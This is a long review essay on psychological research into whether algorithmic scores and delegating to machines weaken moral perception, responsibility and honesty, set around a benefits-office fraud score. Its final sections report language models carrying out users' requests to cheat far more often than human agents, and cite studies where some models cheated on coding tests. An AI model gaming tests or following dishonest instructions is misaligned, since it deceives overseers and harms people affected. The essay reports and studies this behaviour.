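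The effect reversed when the dancing robot had extraordinary vision. People who saw it dehumanised others less than those who saw the parkour robot. Kim and McGill attribute this to contrast, since people would not see a machine with X-ray vision as a typical human. The reversal also counts against the rival explanation that impressive machines make people seem inferior, because the most capable robot should then have increased dehumanisation the most.

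The last two rows matter most for the benefits office. The diagnostic program analysed scans and patient records and recommended treatment, which is much closer to scoring than a dancing robot is. People who read about it dehumanised others no more than those who read about the survey program. However, the survey program also processed personal data, and every group in the experiment was exposed to AI, so the comparison can't rule out that both programs had some effect. It does show that the extra dehumanisation came from apparent emotion rather than greater analytical power.

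Kim and McGill also found an effect on a choice with real consequences. They had 280 participants read that AI either could or could not truly understand emotions, and then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses. Participants could enter a draw for either an Amazon or a Costco gift card. About 65% of those who had read that AI could understand emotions chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of the others. This is a modest difference in a shopping decision, and participants who chose Amazon may have noticed the workers' situation and wanted the card anyway.

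If these findings carry over to offices, the caseworker's fraud score is less of a concern than a chatty assistant that says it understands her stress. But the experiments measured participants' views of people in general and of employees, minutes after they saw the machine. No participant had to make a decision about a particular person the machine had assessed.

### Being scored at work

Being scored may also affect how people treat others. *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article from the TUM School of Management in Munich by Armin Granulo, Sara Caprioli, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni, describes a series of studies on employees whose manager is partly or wholly an algorithm. The researchers first surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics, and found that those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help colleagues, even after accounting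 for job satisfaction, income and the size of the organisation. But a survey cannot rule out that firms with less helpful staff are the ones that adopt such systems.

The researchers therefore ran a field experiment with a German van-rental company. They paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans, and randomly assigned each worker to be guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. They then asked the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. Workers assigned to the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality. The two groups' slogans were about equally good, so the workers assigned to the algorithm had not simply stopped trying.

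A third study tested whether the effect depends on what the algorithm is used for. Participants read about a workplace where a human manager, with or without an algorithm's help, either evaluated performance or planned schedules. The algorithm reduced people's motivation to help others only when the task was evaluation. Scheduling software also represents employees as data, so that alone can't explain the result, and being judged by the algorithm seems to matter more. The effect persisted even though a human manager made the evaluation with the algorithm's help, as in most decision support.

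One possible explanation is that people who feel like instruments start to treat their coworkers as instruments too. The researchers advise firms to involve employees in how they use the algorithms, partly so that employees feel less objectified. But someone might also withhold advice because she is annoyed with her employer or sees no point in being generous when only measured output counts. In either case, she could still notice that a colleague needs help.

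These studies also look at a different person from the one in the usual worry about scores. The gig workers were themselves evaluated, and the researchers measured how they treated their peers. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a caseworker ranked by how many claims she closes in an hour. She might well have less patience for a colleague's question, and perhaps for a claimant's phone call, though the latter is a guess. In the logistics survey, helpfulness dropped less where workers regularly met and talked, so regular contact may help.

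### Leaving out the human

The philosophers Fritts and Cabrera begin with a 2019 survey of human resources staff, which received 484 responses. The most common ethical worry about hiring algorithms, ahead of bias, was that they would "dehumanise" recruitment. Fritts and Cabrera think respondents with this worry meant that a human would be missing from the process. They also think algorithmic hiring clearly does not involve seeing applicants as subhuman.

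Fritts and Cabrera ask what is wrong with leaving the human out of hiring, since nobody minds a robot vacuuming the floor. They draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of artificial values, which says that people ordinarily care about many conflicting things they can't precisely compare, while a game's designer gives players one clear goal, such as getting three crosses in a row. Fritts and Cabrera argue that a hiring algorithm similarly replaces a recruiter's complicated appreciation of a person with fixed weights from a programmer. Their example is a ballet dancer who has trained since childhood and learns that software will judge her audition from film and millions of data points. Even if she gets the job, she may feel that nobody was moved by her dancing and that she won because her attributes added up to more than anyone else's.

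The example is persuasive about the dancer's experience, but it gives little evidence of how the ballet company will see her once she arrives. Fritts and Cabrera also dismiss the psychological kind of dehumanisation too quickly. They list eight meanings of the word, including the denial of someone's individuality or subjectivity, and set them all aside because the extreme meaning is obviously out of place in hiring. Haslam's mechanistic form is much milder. A recruiter who sorts 300 applicants by score might come to see them as interchangeable without thinking of them as subhuman.

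The best reply to their argument is that interviews and files also reduce people. An interviewer meets an applicant for perhaps half an hour and may remember a weak handshake or an accent. A paper file contains only what the form asked for. Fritts and Cabrera concede that the same capacity that lets us be moved by someone also lets us be prejudiced. They imagine a second panel whose members each recently had a bad experience with someone who looked a little like the dancer. This panel is unmoved by the same performance and does not hire her.

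The reply is even stronger in a public office. Unlike ballet judges, who may go by their feelings, caseworkers have to apply the same rules to charming and rude claimants. Eligibility rules already have the artificial clarity that Fritts and Cabrera object to, and claimants have good reason to want it. A score that gives two late reports the same weight for everyone at least does not depend on the caseworker's mood.

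A file is incomplete, but unlike a score, it can contain details that nobody planned for, such as a scribbled note that the claimant's younger child has been in hospital. If the caseworker can open the file with one click and has time to read it, the score does the claimant little harm. If she has forty claims to clear before lunch, the score may be all she ever sees of him. Much of the harm that critics attribute to scores may therefore depend on workload.

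### What a direct test would look like

These experiments give only indirect support to the central claim, that a score makes a decider see less of the person it describes. None of them showed a decider a score and then measured how she saw or treated that person. Small and colleagues' donors saw statistics about strangers, Kim and McGill's participants saw robots and software, and the gig workers were the ones being evaluated.

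Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether representing people as numbers is itself dehumanising. They could show different caseworkers the same file with the red 82, a green 12 or no score, then ask how much the claimant was capable of feeling. If numbers themselves dehumanise, caseworkers should credit him with less capacity to feel under either score than with no score. If only the red 82 has this effect, they are reacting to the accusation rather than the number.

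## Whether algorithmic support lowers felt responsibility

A caseworker may fully recognize that a claimant has feelings and still think someone else is responsible for his suspension. Engineers built the fraud score, a manager chose the threshold, and she only clicked "confirm". Psychologists were studying how people come to feel less responsible in such situations long before offices had decision support, and several recent experiments have tested whether relying on a machine has the same effect.

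### How people share responsibility

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané proposed diffusion of responsibility to explain why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help. In their 1968 experiment, students talking over an intercom heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that only they could hear him, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear him too. Darley and Latané reasoned that each extra witness takes on part of the duty to help and part of the blame for doing nothing.

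Sharing a decision also affects how people treat someone who depends on them. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, review experiments with the dictator game, in which one person splits money with another who has no say. In one experiment, 26% of people chose a selfish split when they decided alone, compared with 65% when two people decided together and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In another study, groups of two to eight people divided 100 responsibility points among themselves after a task, and members of larger groups gave themselves fewer. Part of this decrease is due to group size alone, since an equal share is 50 points in a pair and 12.5 in a group of eight.

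Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which Cummings applied to military software, describes eight ways in which people avoid condemning themselves for causing harm. They can justify the harm by a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse or play down its consequences. They can also displace responsibility onto an authority, diffuse it across a group, or dehumanise or blame the victim. Ochasi argues on theoretical grounds that AI can lead to moral disengagement by changing how people see responsibility.

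Only some of these manoeuvres weaken moral perception. A caseworker who plays down what a suspension does to a family, or dehumanises them, fails to notice or weigh their interests. If she tells herself that the system made the decision, she may see the family as clearly as before and misjudge only her own part. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues had participants punish others with what they believed were electric shocks. The experiment varied shared responsibility and dehumanising descriptions of the victims separately, and each led to harsher punishment. Harsh treatment alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has stopped noticing a person's interests or stopped feeling responsible for what happens to them.

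Ethicists also use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe institutions, regardless of how responsible the people in them feel. A doctor, for example, may feel more or less responsible for a harm than she legally is. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss a "digital tumour board", software that scores breast cancer treatments using data on earlier patients and doctors' past decisions. If a recommendation harms a patient, the physician, the hospital or the developers could be to blame. Bleher and Braun think this can leave nobody answering for the harm, but that it can also prompt a fairer division of responsibility.

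### Asking people and timing them

Measuring felt responsibility by asking people about it has two problems. People may give the answer that sounds best, and *Sense of Agency*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it.

Psychologists therefore also use time-interval estimates, which rely on an effect called intentional binding. People perceive a voluntary key press as later than it was and the tone that follows as earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. Participants estimate the gap in milliseconds or hold down a key for as long as it seemed to last. Researchers usually compare these estimates with estimates for events the participant only watched, and interpret a shorter perceived gap (stronger binding) as a stronger sense of agency.

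Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, note that some experiments found binding as strong for involuntary movements as for voluntary ones, which supports the rival view that binding reflects perceived causation. They suggest that binding measures a basic feeling of having caused something, while a rating measures a considered judgment of how much control one had.

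### When only one option is left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

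Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Restricting the options improved accuracy only when the AI left participants one action. They could still reject that action, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

The single-option group had good reason to feel less responsible, because they could hardly have done anything else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. More surprisingly, people with several options felt responsible for the crash even though every option led to the same result, so having a choice seems to have been enough. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices" that keep a supervisor feeling responsible without giving her any real influence.

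This suggests that software in the benefits office could rule out some responses to a claim without making the caseworker feel less responsible, as long as she still has a real decision to make. But the experiment measured responsibility with a single question about a crashed drone, and participants did not see anyone the crash might have hurt. They reported feeling responsible for a failed task, which is different from feeling responsible towards a person.

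### AI help compared with no help

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators in a fictional scenario. The cadets saw a grid in which a white cell represented an enemy and each of 100 grey cells represented a group of ten allies. If they held fire, the enemy killed five allies. Attacking killed the enemy but, in the morally hard trials, also put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk. With 20 allies and a 40% risk of death, for example, attacking would kill eight allies on average, three more than holding fire.

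In separate blocks, the cadets worked with a basic visual aid, then with an added scale of the risk to allies or a yes-or-no recommendation. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

| Help from the system | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Basic visual aid | 84 |
| Visual aid and risk scale | 72 |
| Visual aid and recommendation | 59 |

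Both kinds of extra help, the risk scale and the recommendation, lowered felt responsibility, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. With a recommendation, the cadets still felt much more responsible than not. Intentional binding did not change with the amount of help.

In a follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues compared no AI with an "aggressive" and a "conservative" AI. The AI's input influenced cadets' decisions in the morally hard trials, and cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI. Binding was stronger in the morally hard trials. The responsibility result compares working with and without AI, while the binding result compares trials by moral difficulty, so together they don't show that cadets kept an implicit sense of responsibility when the AI lowered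 the responsibility they reported. In the earlier study, binding was weaker in the hard trials, though a programming flaw may have distorted that result.

Le and colleagues found that the two measures gave conflicting results within the same comparison. Their participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red and they lost the maximum number of points. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a program shown as a smiling cartoon face that stopped the circle in 30% of trials. In the first experiment, with 123 people, average ratings of control fell from 69 out of 100 alone to 63 with Bobby. Yet participants perceived the gap between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour as shorter with Bobby, at 91% of its true length instead of 98%. In the second, with 102 people, ratings of control fell from 72 to 62 and the perceived gap from 89% to 84%.

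Le and colleagues suggest that Bobby turned stopping the circle into a choice. People working alone had to act to avoid the worst result, whereas those working with Bobby could have left it to him, and having alternatives is known to strengthen binding. However, the statistical evidence for the change in binding is weak, and earlier experiments suggest the opposite. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants showed binding when working with a human partner but not with a computer, even when they knew that they had caused the tone themselves. Across studies, binding has risen, fallen or stayed the same when people worked with machines. People have more consistently reported feeling less control or responsibility than when they worked without help.

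When Bobby could only watch, participants felt about as much control as they did alone. So a program that suspends a payment on Friday unless the caseworker steps in might lower her sense of control more than a score that has no effect until she decides. The cadets' system also could not fire, but its advice still made them feel less responsible. People may see an adviser as sharing in a decision even if they don't think it controls the outcome.

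Bobby's personality may also have mattered. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes him as a partner who would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle in time. Le and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt less control beside a robot but not beside a mechanical pump. A fraud score is more like the pump because it has no face or feelings.

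### A machine partner compared with a human one

Working alone is an unrealistic baseline for officials who have always made decisions with managers and colleagues and followed a rulebook. A better test is whether an algorithm lowers felt responsibility more than another person would.

In an experiment Kirchkamp and Strobel published in 2019, players could either take €12 and leave a recipient €2, or give everyone €10. They decided alone, with another person or with a computer. In the shared versions, the unequal split went ahead only if both deciders chose it. The computer chose it as often as people had in earlier sessions, and its share went to a person who had no say in the decision. Players with a computer therefore faced the same odds and affected the same number of people as players with a human partner.

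Players chose selfishly more often with a computer than alone, but the kind of partner made no clear difference to their choices, felt responsibility or guilt. This result deserves some caution, because a 2017 conference version reported a strong effect of the partner on felt responsibility that the later versions do not. The result fits with Thomas Burke's doctoral thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*. In its three experiments, participants reported less control with a partner than alone, whether Burke told them the partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

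Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people may even accept more responsibility when working with an AI than with another person. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that processed loans and later turned out to have made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a 100-point slider.

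When participants imagined being on the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague. The difference was 9 to 14 points when they judged another employee. One reason seems to be that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a colleague. In the study that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for just under half of the difference. How much of a mind participants thought the AI had did not explain the effect.

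These studies have serious limits. No participant processed a loan or harmed an applicant, and the researchers did not preregister their predictions. The slider also measures shares of a fixed total, so a participant may give herself a larger share when paired with an AI than with a colleague simply because a program, unlike a colleague, can't accept blame. She might still feel less responsible than if she had made the mistake alone, but the studies didn't test this because no group worked alone.

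### Excusing oneself

People also use the machine's part in a decision more readily to excuse themselves than to excuse others. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that they, or someone called Alex, had set a self-driving Tesla to "Assertive" mode and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. They judged themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0 on a scale from −50 (worst) to 50 (best). They also credited the car with slightly more agency when they imagined owning it (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7).

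The difference was small, and both judgments were harsh. Dong and Bocian's explanation is that people attribute more responsibility to the AI when it suits them. Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study suggests that people are about as lenient towards themselves when no AI is involved. Participants gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave another employee when the partner was an AI, and 9.8 points less when the partner was a human.

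### What each study compared

The results look contradictory mainly because the researchers used different baselines.

| Comparison | Study | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| More AI help or less | Salatino and colleagues | Less responsibility with more help |
| Artificial partner or working alone | Le and colleagues | Less control with the partner |
| Computer or human partner | Kirchkamp and Strobel | No clear difference in responsibility |
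| Imagined AI or human teammate | Nyilasy and colleagues | A larger share for the human beside an AI |
| One option or several | Faas and colleagues | Less responsibility only with one option |
| Oneself or someone else, both with an AI | Dong and Bocian | Milder judgment of oneself |

People can feel less responsible with AI help than they would alone, yet at least as responsible as they would working with a colleague. If so, a caseworker who gets a fraud score instead of a colleague's opinion should feel about as responsible as before. If she gets both, she might feel less responsible than with the opinion alone, much as Darley and Latané's students were less likely to help when there were more witnesses. Most offices add a machine to an existing human team, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

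### Less responsible, but still aware

People can feel less responsible for someone and still see that person just as clearly. Darley and Latané noticed that many of the students who had not gone for help were trembling when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. They seemed more upset than the students who had reported the seizure. They had noticed him and cared what happened to him, but had not decided that it was up to them to act.

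The cadets' decision times suggest something similar. The cadets took an average of 4.6 seconds on morally hard trials and 2.3 seconds when an attack endangered no allies. A recommendation did not measurably shorten their decision times in the hard trials, although it lowered their felt responsibility by 25 points. This evidence is weak because 31 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the cadets may have spent the time on arithmetic. Salatino and colleagues also concede that the display did not clearly show the victims as individuals.

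Wanting to avoid responsibility can even be a sign of concern for others. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, people who had previously shown they cared about others' payoffs were more likely to involve the AI in splitting the money than people who mostly cared about their own. Those who involved the AI gave the recipient less.

Weaker responsibility can still leave the affected person worse off. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* describes an experiment in which participants could take on some of the pain that an error had caused their partner. They took on more when they alone had made the error than when both players had. Some may simply have thought they owed half as much because they were half at fault. A comparable case in benefits decisions would be a caseworker who knows that a claimant has two children to feed but leaves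 it to her manager to ring him.

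## Delegating to a machine and the willingness to cheat or harm

People can avoid responsibility for an unpleasant decision by handing it to somebody else. A manager in the benefits office might tell a deputy to find savings, or set the fraud software a savings target. Either way, claimants lose money without her choosing which ones. Economists first studied this kind of delegation between people, using games in which one player can gain at another's expense. Their experiments are a useful baseline because people find ways to be selfish indirectly even without a machine.

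### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) asked whether people who act generously in experiments care about others or mainly dislike looking unfair. They use "moral wiggle room" to mean uncertainty about the effects of an action that lets people be selfish without having to see themselves as selfish.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) recounts an experiment in which one group of "dictators" could take $6 and leave a recipient $1, or take $5 and leave the recipient $5. In this group, 74% chose the even split. A second group saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the $6 option was equally likely to leave the recipient $1 or $5, and that the $5 option would leave the other amount. They could click to find out which, at no charge, but 44% did not, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that the $6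 option left the recipient $1, only 25% took it. Together, these figures imply that when taking the $6 hurt the recipient, dictators in the second group took it about half the time, roughly twice as often as those in the first.

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable interpretation, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Such people are not making excuses, although they could have found out with one click whether the sacrifice would help.

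Unlike the identifiable victim effect, this result has held up well. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (*Ignorance by choice*, 2023) pooled data from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. But avoidance rates ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies reported by Grossman and Hua (*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 2025). In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when the information appeared by default.

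Grossman and Hua also think that inattention may explain a sizeable share of these choices, which matters for moral perception. A dictator who avoids the button because she suspects what it will show has noticed that her choice could leave someone worse off, while one who skips it in a hurry may never have thought about that person. The two choices look the same in the data. A caseworker who suspends a payment because of a score of 82, without opening the file, could likewise be avoiding what is in it or just be busy.

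### Letting someone else be unfair

In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), students played in groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and player B 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs. In some versions, A could delegate the decision to B, who had just as much to gain from the unfair split. In some versions, a receiver could also give up one point to take up to seven from the other players.

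| What A did when he could delegate | No punishment possible | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the unfair split | 66% | 17% |
| Chose the fair split | 17% | 28% |
| Let B decide | 17% | 56% |

When receivers could not punish anyone, most As chose the unfair split themselves. When receivers could punish, As turned to delegating the choice to B. Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from an A who chose the unfair split himself. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating was the most profitable choice for A, with expected earnings of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

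An A who delegates for this reason must have noticed the receivers, since he foresees whom they will blame. The receivers were no worse off overall when A could delegate. With punishment possible, the unfair split occurred in 39% of groups when A could delegate and in 38% when he could not. The rates were similar because most Bs chose the fair split, though with only 36 and 32 groups, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

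Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. This is closer to delegating to a machine, since there is no point in punishing a die. In this version, 39% of As used the die. Receivers took 2.98 points from an A whose die had produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 from an A who had chosen it himself. A could therefore still shift some of the blame, but less than when he delegated to a person.

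### A dial instead of a lie

People can delegate to software in more ways than they can to another person. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether some of these ways make cheating easier. They reasoned that cheating makes people uncomfortable because they see themselves as dishonest or others do, and that they should feel less of this discomfort when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it to.

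Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who reported a 6 every time would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
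|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | About 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | What to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always 6 | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | A dial setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, 801 people did the same task, but those with a machine could choose whether to use it. About half used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Vague instructions therefore did not make people more likely to delegate, but they did make those who delegated more likely to cheat.

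Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness therefore cannot explain the whole decline, since someone who writes a rule to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has spelled out the lie. Perhaps people find it easier to set up a lie once in advance than to tell it roll by roll.

The 15% figure also needs careful interpretation. The dial had seven settings, and participants who chose a middle one counted as partial cheaters, though they may have seen it as a reasonable compromise. "Maximize profit" is also an ordinary business goal. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but these labels don't mention lying either. Their main findings held when they analysed the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest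 and dishonest.

Participants who chose the training data are less likely to have misunderstood what they were doing. A separate group looked at the same three sets of examples, and the most common prediction for each was correct. Most participants who chose the set with only 6s therefore probably knew what the machine would report, even though they never had to say it.

### Cheating without a victim in view

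The die-roll experiments show that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. They do not show that delegating makes people less aware of a victim, because the extra cents come from a research budget and there is no individual victim. The task does not bring anyone else's interests to mind, so a participant may set the dial to profit without becoming less aware of them.

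The researchers' explanation is about self-image. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary of the work, quotes co-author Zoe Rahwan on "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This is distance from one's own act, whereas drone crews and bureaucrats are distant from the people they affect. In the chain from noticing to acting, the dial seems to weaken owning. This is an inference from behaviour, because Köbis and colleagues could not find a clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions.

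A manager who sets a savings target could avoid having to say "suspend the father of two" and could also never learn that he exists. The die-roll task isolates the first effect. To test the second, researchers could have cheaters win money at one particular participant's expense, describe that person to everyone beforehand, and ask afterwards what people with the dial and people with explicit rules remember about her.

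### Splitting money through ChatGPT

In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, a particular person did stand to lose. Participants dividing $10 with a recipient could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment much longer for them, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, a simple program followed the same steps in place of ChatGPT, which was meant to separate the effect of an apparently responsible agent from that of merely having an intermediary.

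Participants decided for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may already have been less generous. Suppose that 35 people in a group of 100 intend to give $2 and the other 65 intend to give $4. If only those 35 involve ChatGPT, its users will give half as much as everyone else, even though using it didn't change what anyone gave. The average gift across all 100 will be $3.30 whether or not the experimenters offer ChatGPT. If involving ChatGPT does make people less generous, the average should be lower in a group that gets the offer than in a randomly chosen group that doesn't.

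Tontrup and Sprigman found that more generous people tended to involve ChatGPT, which counts against the simplest form of self-selection, in which selfish people use the AI and would have given little anyway. But a usually generous person who has decided to keep more this time has the most reason to want an excuse. She may have decided this before she involved ChatGPT, in which case using it eased her conscience without changing the recipient's share.

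Köbis and colleagues' first study avoids this problem because it randomly assigned who had to delegate, and delegating still reduced honesty. Its weakness is that no individual lost anything. An experiment that randomly required some people to use ChatGPT while dividing money with a real recipient would combine the strengths of both.

### Handing over a choice between children

People also delegate moral decisions when they have nothing to gain financially. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 participants in two experiments a choice between real donations. Unless they intervened, $5 would buy a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. They could instead send $7 to another charity, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers paid out the donations for one participant in ten.

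Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant, whose own choice would count for both of them. Others could delegate it to an AI they were told nothing about. Those who delegated knew they would never find out which charity got the money.

| Participants | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, mostly students | 6.75% | 17% |
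| Second experiment, representative German and US samples | 18.32% | 27.8% |
| Second experiment, real donations only | 15.93% | 29.74% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donations only | 20.67% | 25.92% |

This was surprising because people usually say in surveys that machines should not make moral decisions. When the donation was real, people became less willing to leave the choice to another person and more willing to leave it to an AI (last two rows). Hüholt and Szech suggest that participants felt a duty to decide when the alternative was another human like themselves, but could tell themselves that an AI might decide better.

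In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, while hardly anyone said this about a human delegate. Those who said it about the AI had no information to support it. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated ordinary people.

The second experiment tested whether such beliefs are self-serving. All participants rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to an AI, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so greater use of AI by people who already admired it can't by itself explain the higher ratings. Hüholt and Szech infer that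 people inflated their ratings of the AI when they had a reason to want its help.

The inference is reasonable, but the effect is small and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. The two versions also differed in more than the stakes. Participants with a hypothetical donation said only whether they would delegate, and knew they would not have to pick a charity either way. Those with a real donation had to choose within 20 seconds or hand the choice over, which could have made them think harder about what an AI might be able to do.

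None of this amounts to cheating or harm. Delegators took nothing from the children, and someone who can't decide between one net and seven doses of vitamin A may reasonably delegate the choice. The result also doesn't suggest that delegators failed to notice the children. Everyone read about both charities and saw a picture of a child receiving help before they could delegate. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy, which would be strange if delegators had been indifferent. Delegating let people stop thinking about the children afterwards and guaranteed that they would never learn which of them got help. A single experiment cannot show whether someone who delegates such decisions every day would eventually notice less before delegating.

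### Asking in words

Language models let people instruct a machine in the same words they would use with a person. In Köbis and colleagues' third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a machine. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules and far lower than that with the dial. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans.

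Some of the writers may have hinted at cheating without asking for it openly. Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating than the writers admitted to. But people can be vague with human subordinates too, and the readers did not find the instructions for machines any more dishonest than those for people.

A fourth study added a party that lost money when participants cheated. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, and an agent then declared their income for them. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, which most participants strongly supported. This time, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Independent readers again saw no difference. Because the loser was a large charity, the study is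 still not a close test of whether people overlook a particular person.

### The subordinate who might refuse

The human and machine agents differed from each other much more than their instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for complying. Nearly all agents followed honest instructions, but when told to cheat as much as possible, only 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

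The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines those written for people, so the wording did not cause it. They also tested other models on requests for full cheating at dice. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced compliance more than general reminders about fairness did.

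These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Two experiments suggest how widely models vary, although they measured cheating on coding tests, not obedience to dishonest requests. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.5 cheated in all 60 of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of trials, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found the same extremes, with GPT-5.6 Sol cheating every time and Claude Opus 5.5 never. The 98% compliance rate therefore describes particular models, and an organisation that delegates to a machine would need to test the one it uses.

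If a machine complies more readily than a person would, people can do more damage through it without becoming any worse themselves. Given the same 100 fully dishonest die-roll requests, from the same people in the same state of mind, human agents would carry out 42 and GPT-4 would carry out 93. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a theoretical model, where AI delegates can change how common moral behaviour is in a population while each person's preferences stay fixed. A rise in wrongdoing after an office automates therefore does not prove that anyone's moral perception has declined.

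Refusal may nevertheless matter for moral perception, because a subordinate who objects usually gives a reason. Suppose the manager orders caseworkers to suspend everyone with a score above 75, and one replies that a man who scored 82 has two children and will miss his rent. The manager had not noticed the children and now has to decide with them in mind. If she gives the same order to software that can only apply the threshold, nobody tells her about them. Köbis and colleagues measured what agents did with their instructions, not whether a refusal made anyone reconsider, so this benefit of human subordinates is plausible but untested.

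Human subordinates may also refuse less often than these experiments suggest. The participants were strangers who risked losing only a small bonus, whereas an employee could lose her job. Some may have refused because they suspected a trick or feared breaking the rules of the study. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, where delegates shared in the profits, about 40% of them chose the unfair split without being told to. Most of Milgram's participants also obeyed when the learner was out of sight. How much protection claimants lose when software replaces a caseworker therefore depends on whether she was free to object and whether her manager ever listened when she did.

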